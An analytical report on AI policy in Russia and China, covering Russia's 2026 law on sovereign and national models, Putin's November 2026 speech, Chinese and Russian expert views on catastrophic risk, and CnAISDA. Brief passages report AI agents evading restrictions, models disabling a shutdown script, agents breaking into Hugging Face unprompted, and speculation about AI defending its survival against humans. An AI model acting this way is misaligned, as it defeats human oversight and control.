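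President Vladimir Putin sets the direction of AI policy by decree and in speeches at AI Journey, a yearly conference run by Sber, the country's largest bank. In early 2026 he created a presidential commission to coordinate the spread of AI through the economy and public administration. The commission is now responsible for preparing the next national strategy, according to Эксперт's *Владимир Путин предложил обновить стратегию развития ИИ до 2036 года*. The Ministry of Digital Development drafts the detailed rules.

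The Federal Security Service (FSB) also shares responsibility for data policy and protects critical networks, according to Ignatov and Kerimi (2025) in *Russia's securitised approach to AI sovereignty*. Roskomnadzor, which supervises the media and the internet, is deeply involved in data policy too. The state owns half of Sber, which makes the GigaChat models. Ignatov and Kerimi count Yandex, the leading search company and maker of YandexGPT, among the firms the state influences indirectly, through owners with ties to the government.

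Sber and Yandex also help write the rules. Both belong to the AI Alliance, an industry group that developed the Concept for AI Regulation until 2030, according to Yulia Tseshkovskaya, an adviser to PIR Center, a Russian think tank on international security. She told students at a seminar that Russia does debate regulation, but that the debate is "more closed in nature" and developers seldom speak in public (PIR Center, 2025). American companies also draft rules for themselves, as Anthropic did with its bill, but the Russian state owns half of Sber, while the American government has no such stake in Anthropic.

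### From the 2019 strategy to the 2026 law

Putin approved the National Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence in October 2019 to make Russia one of the leading AI powers by 2030. He revised it in February 2024. The amended strategy describes AI as a possible tool for spreading "prohibited information", a category that in Russia includes a good deal of political speech. It also says that better regulation and ethical norms "should not hinder the pace of development and implementation of AI solutions", as quoted in *Artificial Intelligence Ethics as a Realm of International Discursive Competition* (Pomozova and Litvak, 2025). Pomozova and Litvak, who teach at Moscow universities, call Russia's ethical regulation of AI "unimpressive so far" and think it mostly reacts to what others have published.

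Legislation took much longer. The ruling party, United Russia, had reportedly been working on a draft since 2023. By December 2025, according to Tseshkovskaya, the draft would have required developers to register high-risk systems and would have made misuse a crime. A 2026 version also included a ban on cross-border AI services, a category of "trusted models" and rules on liability. According to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the presidential council on civil law objected that parts of the draft contradicted the Civil Code and undermined copyright, and the drafters removed these provisions.

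The government submitted what remained of the bill on 25 June 2026, and the State Duma, the lower house, passed the first reading on 7 July and the other two the next day. The law, signed by Putin, appeared on the official legal portal on 26 July as Federal Law No. 243-FZ. It has only 13 articles. *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026) lists the criteria for the "large foundation models" the law covers, including at least one billion parameters. Russian businesses already use models with three billion or more, so the threshold separates general models from specialised software rather than singling out the most dangerous models.

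The law creates two privileged kinds of model. A "sovereign" model comes entirely from a Russian company, which must be able to reproduce every stage of its development, including the training. A "national" model also needs a Russian developer, but it may include foreign components that have an open licence. Both must run in Russian-owned data centres inside Russia and pass a check for compliance with Russian law and "traditional spiritual and moral values".

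In return, developers get state support, access to government data and the right to train on openly available copyrighted works without asking the owners. They may also get a captive market, because the government can specify cases in which only sovereign or national models are allowed. Systems that already use other models have until September 2032 to switch, if their data stays in Russia.

Denuo cites the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek as examples of what Russian firms now build on. The "national" category therefore lets a company adapt a Chinese model and still receive official status. Using these models partly addresses the fear of being cut off, because nobody abroad can switch off a model that a Russian company has already downloaded. It does less to address the concern about foreign values, because the original developer chose most of the training data.

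RAPSI's *Госдума приняла закон о суверенных и национальных моделях ИИ* (2026) also lists several amendments that deputies rejected. One, from the Communists, would have made labels on AI-generated content mandatory, as they already are in China. In Russia, large websites must give users a way to label such content, but users decide whether to do it. Another amendment would have made it easier for small and medium-sized companies to get national status. The law adds no new offences or penalties.

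Officials have yet to settle how the system will work. In November 2026 the Ministry of Digital Development published draft by-laws for public consultation. CNews's *Минцифры предложило правила для развития ИИ в России* (2026) sets out the proposed procedure:

- the Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences tests the model against the law and the "cultural context";
- the ministry checks the developer's application and sends it to the security agencies for approval;
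- the government's commission on digital development decides, on the recommendation of its AI subcommittee;
- the ministry enters the approved model in a public register.

The main provisions are due to take effect on 1 March 2027.

### Putin's speech of 26 November 2026

Putin gave his fullest recent account of what he wants from AI in a speech at the AI Journey conference on 26 November. Vedomosti's *Что заявил Путин о стратегии развития ИИ, суверенных моделях и запретах* (2026) and the state news agency TASS summarise the speech by theme.

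He proposed extending the national strategy to 2036 and adding a national action plan. He argued that owning the newest models no longer guarantees superiority, even if people once thought that the leader in AI would become "ruler of the world". In his view, a country also has to reorganise its factories, offices and public services so that people and autonomous systems work well together. He pointed out that the most advanced models keep getting more expensive and that the investments may never pay off, according to Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026). Many Western economists would agree that adoption is important, but the argument is also convenient for a government that cannot pay for the newest models.

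Putin said Russia had already experienced dependence on foreigners and must not again be in a position where somebody presses a "button" and everything stops working. In Interfax's *Путин призвал не допустить использования технологий ИИ против интересов РФ* (2026), he recalled that "our partners simply left" and put Russian enterprises in a difficult position, evidently meaning the foreign companies that withdrew after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. He considered it no less dangerous if foreign suppliers secretly used their software for their own purposes. He therefore said Russia should keep developing sovereign models and set its own requirements for their safety, quality and behaviour.

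He also said that a model trained on foreign values quietly passes them on to millions of users and shapes how they think. He asked researchers to digitise more archives and other reliable material for training Russian models, and called this a matter of "the sovereignty of our thinking". He wants every smartphone in Russia to show a screen where users choose an AI application, with Russian products among the options.

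Putin was more specific about AI agents than Russian leaders usually are about AI. Agents already enter into contracts and make payments, and he wants rules that list the steps they may not take without a person involved. TASS's *AI boundaries without human oversight must be clearly defined — Putin* quotes his warning that agents are becoming "increasingly intelligent and cunning" and get around some restrictions, or try to.

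Putin proposed liability insurance for mistakes made by AI agents, covering both the developer and the service that uses the agent. The digital platforms, banks, business associations and AI Alliance are to agree on rules and submit them to the government, according to Kommersant's *Путин: нужно разработать правовые нормы для ИИ-агентов* (2026). Ignatov and Kerimi mention a July 2024 law that already required AI developers to insure against harm from their products, so Putin presumably wants something broader.

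He also said that incidents involving AI had multiplied around the world, and that specialists were calling October 2026 "black October" because of a surge in AI-enabled cyberattacks. He said the state had to protect its critical infrastructure, citizens and businesses, but immediately warned against "excessive bans" and against trying to block technology, which he considered impossible anyway. Employees who use foreign chatbots at work without permission put personal data and trade secrets at risk, he said, but no administrative measure will stop them, so companies should reorganise their work around AI.

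The Russian state's interest in AI rests on an economic hope. Putin expects AI agents to replace mid-level specialists in some fields soon. American critics usually cite such forecasts as a reason to slow down, but Putin, whose country has a shrinking population and too few workers, called AI "a real opportunity to overcome limitations".

### Which dangers come first

Putin did not rank the dangers, but the law and the speech together suggest an order, based on what the state has done about each danger.

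| Danger | What Putin said in November 2026 | What the state has done |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence and being cut off | Nobody must be able to press a "button" | Law on sovereign and national models; power to require them |
| Foreign influence | Foreign models spread foreign values | Values check for both kinds of model |
| Cyberattack | "Black October" | Calls for protection; no new offences in the AI law |
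| Errors and evasion by AI agents | Agents need limits and insurance | Industry asked to propose rules |

The top half of this ranking is fairly certain, because dependence and foreign values are the only dangers on the list that the new law deals with directly. The bottom half is less certain, because cybersecurity has its own older laws and agencies, and Putin made more concrete proposals about agents than about hackers in the speech.

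Catastrophic loss of control hardly appears in official texts. Developers of sovereign and national models must take measures to keep them secure, write operating rules that include a procedure for decommissioning, and document the models' limitations. The security requirement could also mean keeping models safe, because Russian, like Chinese, has one word, *bezopasnost* (безопасность), for both safety and security. Denuo expects later regulations to specify which measures developers must take. Lawyers' accounts of the 13 articles mention no test for dangerous abilities and no duty to ensure that a person can stop the system.

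The remark about cunning agents comes closest to it in the 2026 speech. Putin described the kind of behaviour that TC260 had listed as a model defect two months earlier, but he concluded only that agents need legal limits. When he spoke of AI as a weapon, he meant a weapon used by people, including in the military sphere.

Putin has given a stronger warning before. Ignatov and Kerimi quote him as saying in 2023 that AI technologies could come to pose "a threat to humanity", comparable to nuclear capabilities, and that governments would have to constrain them. But that same year he rejected calls for a moratorium on advanced AI and told the AI Journey conference that nobody could prohibit technological development. He proposed that Russia become one of the best places in the world to develop AI. Russian law does not visibly reflect his warning of catastrophe. In China, by contrast, TC260 worked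 Xi Jinping's remarks on human control into its next framework.

### The securitisation argument

Ignatov, who works at a presidential academy in Moscow, and Kerimi, of the Technical University of Munich, offer an explanation for this pattern. They use securitisation theory, which the scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in 1998. The theory describes how leaders turn an ordinary political issue into a security threat, so that they can act on it without the usual debate. The process is complete when three conditions hold:

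1. the state argues that something valuable, such as the country or its people, is under threat;
2. it demands extraordinary measures to protect it;
3. it gives a justification for breaking established rules.

The standard example is terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the American government expanded surveillance and set up military tribunals.

Ignatov and Kerimi then go through eight things a country needs for "AI sovereignty", including data, computing power, electricity, skilled people and regulation. They conclude that Russian officials already treat most of these as security matters, or are starting to. In early 2025 they found only two exceptions, the governance of algorithms and the regulatory framework. They predicted that both would also come to be treated as security matters, that security would prevail over market interests in the coming AI law, and that companies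 without close ties to the state would lose ground.

The 2026 law is a fair test of this, and the result is mixed. The security agencies would have to approve every sovereign or national model. The values check treats foreign ideas as a threat, and the government can bar foreign models from whole areas of use. The rejection of the amendment on small companies fits the prediction that Sber, Yandex and others close to the state will gain most.

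But security arguments failed several times while the law was being drafted. The ban on cross-border services and the rules on liability were dropped, and the final law neither requires registration of high-risk systems nor adds criminal penalties. Thotahewage and Tarasenko stress that it does not prohibit foreign models. Experts in civil law forced some of the changes with ordinary legal objections, which suggests that AI was not being treated as an emergency that suspends normal rules. Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) notes that the drafters first meant to regulate the whole AI market but ended up covering only large models.

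Ignatov and Kerimi define securitisation by three conditions but never check each one in each of the eight areas. They show convincingly that Russian leaders describe AI as a threat and that the FSB is involved. They give much less evidence of extraordinary measures or broken rules, and they concede that other countries commonly treat energy as a national security matter. By their definition, Washington's sudden export controls on two Anthropic models in June 2026 look at least as much like securitisation as anything in Law 243-FZ.

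Their evidence therefore supports a narrower claim. The Russian state is extending its control over AI and justifies this on security grounds, but so far it has relied mainly on subsidies, data and privileged access to customers. The list of cases in which only Russian models are allowed could change that. Thotahewage and Tarasenko think the list will mainly cover state information systems but could be broader.

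### What Russia has to work with

According to Notizie.it's *Droni ucraini colpiscono data center russi*, the Kremlin admits that Russia cannot compete with the leading American language models but counts it among five countries in the race. Pomozova and Litvak place Russia lower, in the third or fourth dozen in international rankings of AI.

Chips are probably Russia's hardest problem. The country makes very few electronic components by world standards, and even processors designed there have depended on foreign factories such as TSMC's in Taiwan. Sanctions have made imports harder. Yandex's best supercomputer, Chervonenkis, ranked 19th in the world before the 2022 invasion and 75th by early 2025. For comparison, Epoch AI, an American research group, estimates that one OpenAI site in Abilene, Texas, has computing power equal to about a million Nvidia H100 chips.

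Russia produces plenty of electricity, but not where the data centres are. Kurir's *PUTINOV VELIKI PLAN DOŽIVEO TEŽAK UDARAC!* reports that about 80% of them are in Moscow and St Petersburg, where the grids are close to their limits. The Moscow region was expected to gain 66 megawatts of data-centre capacity in 2026 instead of the planned 199. Sber's chief executive, Herman Gref, complained in September that his company was not on equal terms with Chinese rivals, who face almost no such limits. In his speech, Putin called electricity, grids and components a "bottleneck" and proposed nuclear plants for AI and partnerships between the state and business to build data centres faster.

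Estimates of Russia's gap with the United States and China vary a good deal, partly because they measure different things. The International Data Center Authority's *Global Data Center Report* (2026) gives the electricity data centres consume. The consultancy McKinsey counts installed capacity at the large cloud companies and at centres that rent out space. The press figures, reported by Notizie.it, are for total capacity, and the site does not say who calculated them.

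| Source | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDCA, consumption | 29.2 GW | 8.5 GW | Not in the top five (fifth: Japan, 1.7 GW) |
| McKinsey, installed capacity in 2025 | 36.0 GW | 20.0 GW | – |
| Notizie.it, total capacity | 50.4 GW | 30.9 GW | 1.8 GW |

By IDCA's figures, American data centres use at least 17 times as much power as Russian ones, and Chinese data centres use at least five times as much as Russian ones. The press figures give ratios of 28 for the United States and 17 for China. Russia is far behind even on the lowest of these ratios. However, none of the figures directly measures the ability to train a frontier model, because data centres do much besides AI.

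Russia is also short of money and people. Ignatov and Kerimi report that the state planned to cut its spending on applied research from 458 billion roubles in 2024 to 260 billion in 2026, while the military budget grew. Their figures for AI itself are hard to use. They give 5.2 billion roubles for 2024 and 1,145 billion for a federal AI programme in 2025. The increase is so large that the second figure probably covers digital spending in general. The digital ministry estimated that at least 100,000 IT specialists left the country in 2022 and that 10,000 came back.

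In October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit three Yandex data centres in four days, then a Sberbank AI centre in Balakovo and a St Petersburg site that served the social network VKontakte. The New Indian Express' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* gives the dates. The sites accounted for roughly 11% of Russia's data-centre capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). Yandex restored most services but permanently lost about 3% of the affected customers' cloud data. Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex's data centers could set back Russia's AI development* (2026) reports that computing specialists thought fire and smoke had probably damaged all three of Yandex's supercomputers, and that replacing their Nvidia chips could take years. Yandex has disclosed little about the damage, so these are outside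 estimates.

Russia's sovereignty policy made the attacks more harmful. According to *Data centre warfare* (2026), from DIESL, a research group at Aalto University and Oxford, Ukraine moved critical government and banking systems abroad in 2022, while Russia's own rules and Western sanctions concentrated such systems at home. Under Law 243-FZ, a Russian developer that wants sovereign or national status for its model cannot move it abroad as Ukraine moved its systems, because the model has to run inside Russia.

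## What scientists, advisers and company leaders say in China and Russia

Some Chinese scientists warn publicly that AI could wipe out humanity, in much plainer words than officials use. Others of similar standing think such fears should not hold the technology back. Both views appear at conferences and in the press, so a foreigner can find a quotation for almost any claim about what "the Chinese" think of AI risk.

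### Chinese scientists who warn of catastrophe

Zeng Yi, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing, runs an institute for AI safety and governance and has served on a national committee that helps shape AI policy. On 4 July 2026 he told the World Peace Forum in Beijing that AI might replace humans and drive them extinct, because people have not yet found a way to keep it from exploiting their weaknesses. According to 华侨网's *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026), he believes nobody can build an AI that is mathematically certain to be safe, and concludes that people should never let AI make decisions for them. TC260 lists models that disable a shutdown script, while Zeng also worries about people who hand over control willingly. He said humans will lose control when they want to give up their own responsibility.

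Andrew Yao is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in 2024, he said that humans had found a way to create a new species far more powerful than themselves, and that if they did nothing, "we are going to be eliminated". In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) quote the speech and mention that Xi Jinping has praised Yao's scientific work in a public letter, a sign that Yao is in good standing with the government.

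Zhou Bowen, who directs the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, treats safety mainly as an engineering problem. At WAIC in July 2026 he proposed testing models' abilities, safety and behaviour as agents throughout their development and use. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) contrasts his approach with that of Zeng's group, which tries to define which dangers matter, including existential ones. Zhou also has a stake in how models are tested, because his laboratory releases its own and might one day judge those of its competitors. Triolo saw little public evidence, however, that the laboratory has the legal authority to demand access to competitors' models before release.

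Foreign-policy specialists tend to start from dangers that cross borders. *China-US launch AI dialogue* (2026), an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, summarises what several of them wrote when Trump visited China in May. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University worried that terrorists or criminals would gain new means of attack, and that one country might mistake another's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. Analysts at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an old and respected think tank, warned that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social crises. They cited the International AI Safety Report and Anthropic's Mythos model, so their warning is not independent confirmation of similar Western warnings.

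### Why others put development first

Gao Wen heads Peng Cheng Laboratory and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy. He told a forum on AI cooperation and governance in Hong Kong that development matters most and should not be restricted because of various fears. Sia.ru's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ* attributes this view to "Chinese experts" in its headline but quotes only Gao. The Russian site took his words from the news agency TASS, which took them from the *South China Morning Post*, so the exact wording is uncertain.

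Gao would still restrict systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals, and these include much of what Zeng fears. The two men seem to disagree more about whether the possibility of AI escaping control justifies slowing work on all other systems than about whether it could happen.

Some scientists are as concerned about being shut out as about the technology. In April 2026, 16 state-affiliated scientific societies issued a joint statement that made security the "baseline requirement" for AI research and opposed "technological hegemony" and "exclusive 'small circles'", according to Xinhua's *Chinese scientific groups launch initiative on open, fair global AI governance*. Two weeks earlier, several Chinese scientific groups had announced a boycott of a leading AI conference after its organisers, citing an American sanctions list, barred some Chinese scholars from submitting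 papers. In May, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University counted loss of control among the high-risk issues on which the two countries should cooperate, but warned against using AI security as an all-purpose reason to restrict civilian AI, open-source models and scientific exchange.

Chinese company leaders generally talk about products. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* attributes this to fierce competition among internet companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance, and to state encouragement. Xi has told the industry to "prioritize practical application", so talking about applications pleases the government as well as customers.

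Alvin Wang Graylin, who talked to people from Chinese laboratories at WAIC, found that the leading laboratories generally treat safety as regulatory compliance and that loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. Several people told him that if the US government really cared about safety, it would allow Chinese companies more computing power, because laboratories that are short of it are more likely to skimp on testing. That is plausible, but the companies also want more computing power for other reasons.

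Paul Triolo attended the same conference and was much more impressed, writing that China's safety community "has come a long way". The two accounts are compatible, because Triolo wrote mainly about research institutes and standards bodies. Together they suggest that safety research in China has grown faster than interest in it among the companies that would have to apply it.

### Do Chinese companies and officials expect AGI soon?

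People who think AGI is decades away have less reason to fear it now, and a country that does not seek AGI is not racing to build it first. Chinese executives disagree about how close it is. Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, once predicted that AGI would take until at least 2034, while Elon Musk was predicting 2026. By June 2026, Tencent's chief AI scientist was a former OpenAI researcher who wants to build AGI, according to Awesome Capital's *China may move toward U.S. path on AI as firms poach employees* (2026), a blog's copy of a news report. According to Graylin, DeepSeek is working on models that handle more than text because it considers that ability a prerequisite for AGI.

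Some of the confusion arises because people define AGI differently. Graylin reports that Chinese laboratories define it as "smart enough to do human work" and regard it as one long-term goal among several. Some Americans use the term for something closer to an all-powerful mind.

Western analysts have argued for more than a year over whether China is serious about AGI. Those who think it is can point to official plans. A contributor to China Brief (2025), a publication of the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, wrote in October that AGI was "now written into China's operating system for modernization". The evidence included the State Council's "AI+" plan of August 2025, which set milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. *Wuhan's AI Development*, from the Georgetown research centre CSET, goes further and describes AGI as a goal shared by DeepSeek, other companies, research institutes and the national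 government.

Others thought that China, at least, was not racing. *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (The Wire China, 2025) argues that Beijing puts long-term development first. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* (April 2025) is an imaginary debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic". ChinaTalk concluded that Xi had not concentrated national resources on AGI and that the excitement over DeepSeek was going into everyday products such as air conditioners. It also objected that the question treats China as a single actor. In December 2025 Dean Ball, the main author of Trump's AI Action Plan, said that China did not strike him as "that AGI-pilled", slang for being convinced that AGI is coming and will change everything.

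New models have since weakened one argument for this view. In mid-2026 the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai released Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, whose quality surprised people who thought Chinese laboratories had neglected the frontier. A 2026 article in The Wire China calls it a misconception to infer from Beijing's economic focus that China is not "AGI-pilled". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) still concluded in October that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, but the works it cites on China's conduct predate Kimi K3.

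The two camps are partly answering different questions. A company may want to build AGI but not expect it soon, and a government may expect AGI but not organise a crash programme to build it. Chinese laboratories have shown with their strong models that they can compete near the frontier, but a company has commercial reasons to build such models whatever it believes about AGI.

China's Five-Year Plan of March 2026 fits either view. It includes a call to "explore pathways" towards AGI, according to the translation in ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, but this comes after several other kinds of AI, and the next sentence promotes models for particular industries. The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, is also ambiguous. Its first word, *tongyong* (通用), appears in the plan's phrase for ordinary general-purpose models too, so an official who writes about AGI may mean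 something less ambitious than an American reader assumes. AGI is evidently an official long-term aim and the main aim of some companies. Nobody has produced public evidence of a state crash programme to reach it first, and what Chinese leaders privately expect is unknown.

### An early collection of expert statements

*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) was an early attempt to compare what Chinese and American experts say about the gravest dangers of AI. Wasil and Durgin first searched for the Chinese term for AGI, then drew further search terms from the results, such as 生存风险 (existential risk) and 对齐 (alignment, the effort to make AI pursue the goals people intend). They preferred statements by officials and by senior academics who advise them. Durgin, who is fluent in Chinese, translated those that had no English version.

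Some Chinese scientists have given stark warnings about AI. In 2023 Zhang Ya-Qin, who directs an AI institute at Tsinghua, compared AI to nuclear technology and said it might have been best never to discover uranium and radium. Fang Binxing, a network security specialist at Guangzhou University, wrote in 2020 that AI systems might defend their "right to survive" and fight human beings. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would end in catastrophe by default.

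Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks or threats to safety and security. They did not try to describe the debate over how likely such risks are, so their method cannot show how common the concern is. The search could produce the same handful of quotations whether one in a hundred Chinese AI professors feared extinction or ninety did. The search terms also favor people who are concerned, because someone who thinks AGI is a fantasy has little reason to write about alignment.

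The sample is also tiny, with only seven Chinese quotations on safety and security. Three of them come from a single TC260 document, and two of those three are about censorship. The American half has the same weakness. It relies on statements by politicians and testimony to Congress, and it includes Yoshua Bengio, who works in Montreal.

Wasil and Durgin admit that their method was subjective and not comprehensive. They describe the Chinese scholars who worry about existential risk as an "influential minority", which may well be right, but their data can't confirm it. The collection does show that prominent Chinese scientists were already expressing these fears in public several years before Xi spoke of preventing loss of control over AI.

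### How CnAISDA came about

Wasil and Durgin wrote in 2024 that China had announced no plans for an AI safety institute. By February 2025, China had a rough equivalent, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Singer and colleagues traced its origins through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and Party documents.

The idea of an AI safety institute came from abroad. Britain and the United States announced the first ones at the AI summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, in which China took part. In June 2024 several Chinese speakers at a conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) welcomed the idea of a Chinese institute, and Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network". The next month the Party's leaders called for a system to supervise AI *anquan*, though they did not specify which risks they meant.

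Several groups then competed to become China's national institute. New institutes appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, along with websites that claimed to represent it. The organisers eventually formed a coalition, so the government did not have to choose between them, and launched it at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit.

Singer and colleagues name Yao, Zeng, Xue Lan and Fu Ying as the main builders of CnAISDA. Xue is a policy scholar at Tsinghua who advises the State Council. Fu, a former vice foreign minister, announced CnAISDA in Paris, although its website does not mention her. Members include Tsinghua, BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. A less obvious member is the China Center for Information Industry Development, which belongs to the industry ministry and has had little to do with AI policy abroad. Singer and colleagues suspect that its role may be to represent the development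 side.

CnAISDA calls itself China's version of an AI safety institute, but it had little in common with the British one when Singer and colleagues examined it.

| | British institute | CnAISDA (June 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Form | New government body | Network of existing institutions |
| Staff | Over 100 full-time at the start | No dedicated staff visible |
| Budget | £50 million a year at the start | No separate budget visible |
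| Testing of frontier models | Yes | No, but some members do their own |
| Main work | Testing, research and contacts abroad | Representing China abroad, advising the government |

CnAISDA gives foreign institutes someone to talk to, and its members can pass what they learn on to Chinese officials. Nothing suggests that it can order a company to hand over a model or delay a release. Fu wrote that the government had supported its creation, but it is unclear which ministry did so. Contact with Americans is awkward because the US government has put BAAI on its Entity List, a trade blacklist.

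The group's influence at home is harder to judge. In April 2025 the Politburo discussed AI, and the official summary called for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues took this as a sign that the group might be influencing the leadership, but noted that the group still held a minority position in Chinese AI policy. Similar wording is weak evidence of influence, since officials could have taken the ideas from elsewhere.

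Triolo argued after WAIC in 2026 that China usually spreads work such as AI safety over many bodies, as it has with semiconductors and biotechnology, so foreigners who ask where its AI safety institute is may be asking the wrong question. He sees each of these bodies becoming more specialised, but concedes that China has not yet combined them into a trusted, independent evaluator of frontier models.

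### Russian philosophers and sociologists

The Russian sociologists Andrey Rezaev and Natalia Tregubova think the debate about AGI misses the point. In *Artificial Intelligence: Thirteen Theses* (Rezaev and Tregubova, 2026), they argue that AI is a set of rules made by people and has no destructive instinct. They write that AI can't threaten humans by itself, though someone can program it to do harm, and that the threat to a person comes from another person who uses AI.

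Rezaev and Tregubova's own argument leads to something close to loss of control by another route. They argue that people first build machines, then hand control of the machines to algorithms, and finally can't organise their lives without them. As algorithms deal more and more with each other, humans may no longer be involved at all. Rezaev and Tregubova want society to mark out areas of life that AI may not enter, starting from experiences that machines do not have, such as birth, death and suffering. They blame much of the danger on capitalism, which in their view develops AI for profit and not to improve human life.

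The paper appeared in the spring of 2026, a few months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. That incident is hard to reconcile with the claim that the threat always comes from a human user, because nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

Anna Belobragina, a philosopher at a technical university in Moscow, takes the idea of a runaway machine more seriously. Belobragina (2025), in *"Digital Humanism" as a Way to Overcome the Existential Risks of Using Artificial Intelligence*, draws heavily on two Western writers. From the philosopher Nick Bostrom she takes the fear that AI could suddenly become far more capable, copy itself and set its own goals. From the computer scientist Stuart Russell she takes three principles for safer machines:

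- a machine's only goal should be to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible;
- it should start out uncertain about what those preferences are;
- it should learn about them mainly from how people behave.

Belobragina also discusses digital humanism, a movement whose 2019 Vienna Manifesto calls on people to shape technology according to human values instead of letting it shape them. She suggests studying which values matter to people today and basing ethical algorithms on the results. Russia's new AI law instead starts with values that the state has already chosen.

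Aleksandr Khomyakov, a researcher speaking at an HSE University seminar in Moscow, agreed with the sociologists that the main danger is the human user. He was especially afraid that a talented programmer could flood social media with thousands of messages a second. He also worried about careless use, such as doctors relying on AI to read X-rays. But he expected the danger to change once a system had a model of itself, because it could then refuse instructions, and he wanted safeguards in place before that happened. HSE University's *Why Badly Trained AI Is a Bigger Threat Than a Robot Uprising*, which reports his views, is undated and clearly describes an earlier generation of AI.

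Russian writers on politics and security, such as Ignatov, have other concerns, and Gref's complaint about electricity is little evidence of what he thinks about the dangers. This evidence is far too limited to show what most Russian experts believe, and philosophers' essays don't indicate how much technical safety research Russian laboratories do.

### How to weigh what experts say

Academics are among the main channels through which policy ideas reach Chinese leaders, as Singer and colleagues explain, and university presidents are generally Party officials. A warning from a Tsinghua professor may therefore count for more in Beijing than a similar one from an American professor does in Washington. But access does not show whose advice the leaders take, since Zeng and Gao have both served on national AI committees and give different advice.

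A speaker's audience and interests also matter. Fu announced CnAISDA in an English-language article for foreign readers, where she also defended Chinese open-source models against Bengio, who has warned that publishing ever more powerful models could lead to catastrophe. She granted that open-source models may be easier to misuse but argued that openness helps people find faults. Zeng gave his warning at an international forum, but Guancha, a Chinese news site, reported it in Chinese, so his audience was not only foreign. The same considerations apply to Americans. When Amodei told a Senate committee in 2023 that powerful AI could threaten humanity, he was talking to people who could regulate both his company and its competitors.

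Chinese organisations sometimes adjust the message to the language. CnAISDA's English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name reverses the order. The document it presented in Paris also differs slightly between the two languages. The English version calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version is less concrete, calling for early warnings about such systems without mentioning thresholds.

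The essays of May 2026 took little courage to write. They appeared around Trump's visit, when even *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, was calling AI risk a challenge that China and the United States shared. Fang and Zhang spoke out years earlier, before China's leaders had made the subject safe to discuss, so their statements are better evidence of what they believed.

Reassuring statements need the same care. Laboratory leaders told Graylin in July 2026 that the government had not pressed them to stop releasing open-weight models. But that month Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported that the authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced models. Graylin suggests that the laboratories had not been told, that officials disagreed, or that the planned limits were narrower than a general move away from open models. The leaders may also have known more than they could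 tell a foreign visitor.

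## Studies that compare policy texts systematically

Researchers who compare policy texts systematically decide in advance which documents to include, what to look for in them and how to count it, to avoid the bias of hand-picked quotations. Some read the texts and sort passages by topic, while others use software to find words that tend to occur together. A growing number do both, according to *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026). Setting the rules in advance makes the results easier to check, but careful counting can't make up for a poor choice of documents.

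Two of these studies reached nearly opposite conclusions. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, argue that the European Union, the United States and China use the same words for different things. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, found a good deal of common ground between the United States and China.

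### Word networks

Guo and Zhang took official texts from 2023 to 2025 and moved a 15-word window along each one, recording which terms appeared in it together. They chose 15 words because that is roughly the length of a complicated clause in a policy document. Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so they used software and a list of more than 200 policy terms to split the text into words. They then drew a network for each of the three, with lines joining terms that appeared together often enough.

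Degree centrality measures how well connected a term is. In a network of 50 terms, a term linked to 14 of the other 49 scores 14/49, or 0.286. Guo and Zhang treat the best-connected terms as the main concerns of a country's policy.

To find the closest neighbours of "safety", they used normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI). This compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

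NPMI = ln[p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))] / (−ln p(x,y))

Here p(x) is the share of windows that contain word x, and p(x,y) is the share that contain both words. A score of 0 means the words occur together as often as chance would predict, and 1 means they occur only together. Suppose that out of 1,000 windows, word A occurs in 100, word B in 50 and both in 20. By chance, both would occur in 5 windows (10% of 50), so they occur together four times as often as expected. The natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. Dividing it by −ln 0.02, about 3.91, gives an NPMI of about 0.35.

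| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest to "safety" or *anquan* | Health (0.517) | Robustness (0.383) | Stability (0.242) |
| Second closest | Security (0.319) | Reliability (0.342) | Evaluation (0.226) |
| Best-connected term | High risk (0.367) | Risk (0.388) | *Anquan* (0.286) |

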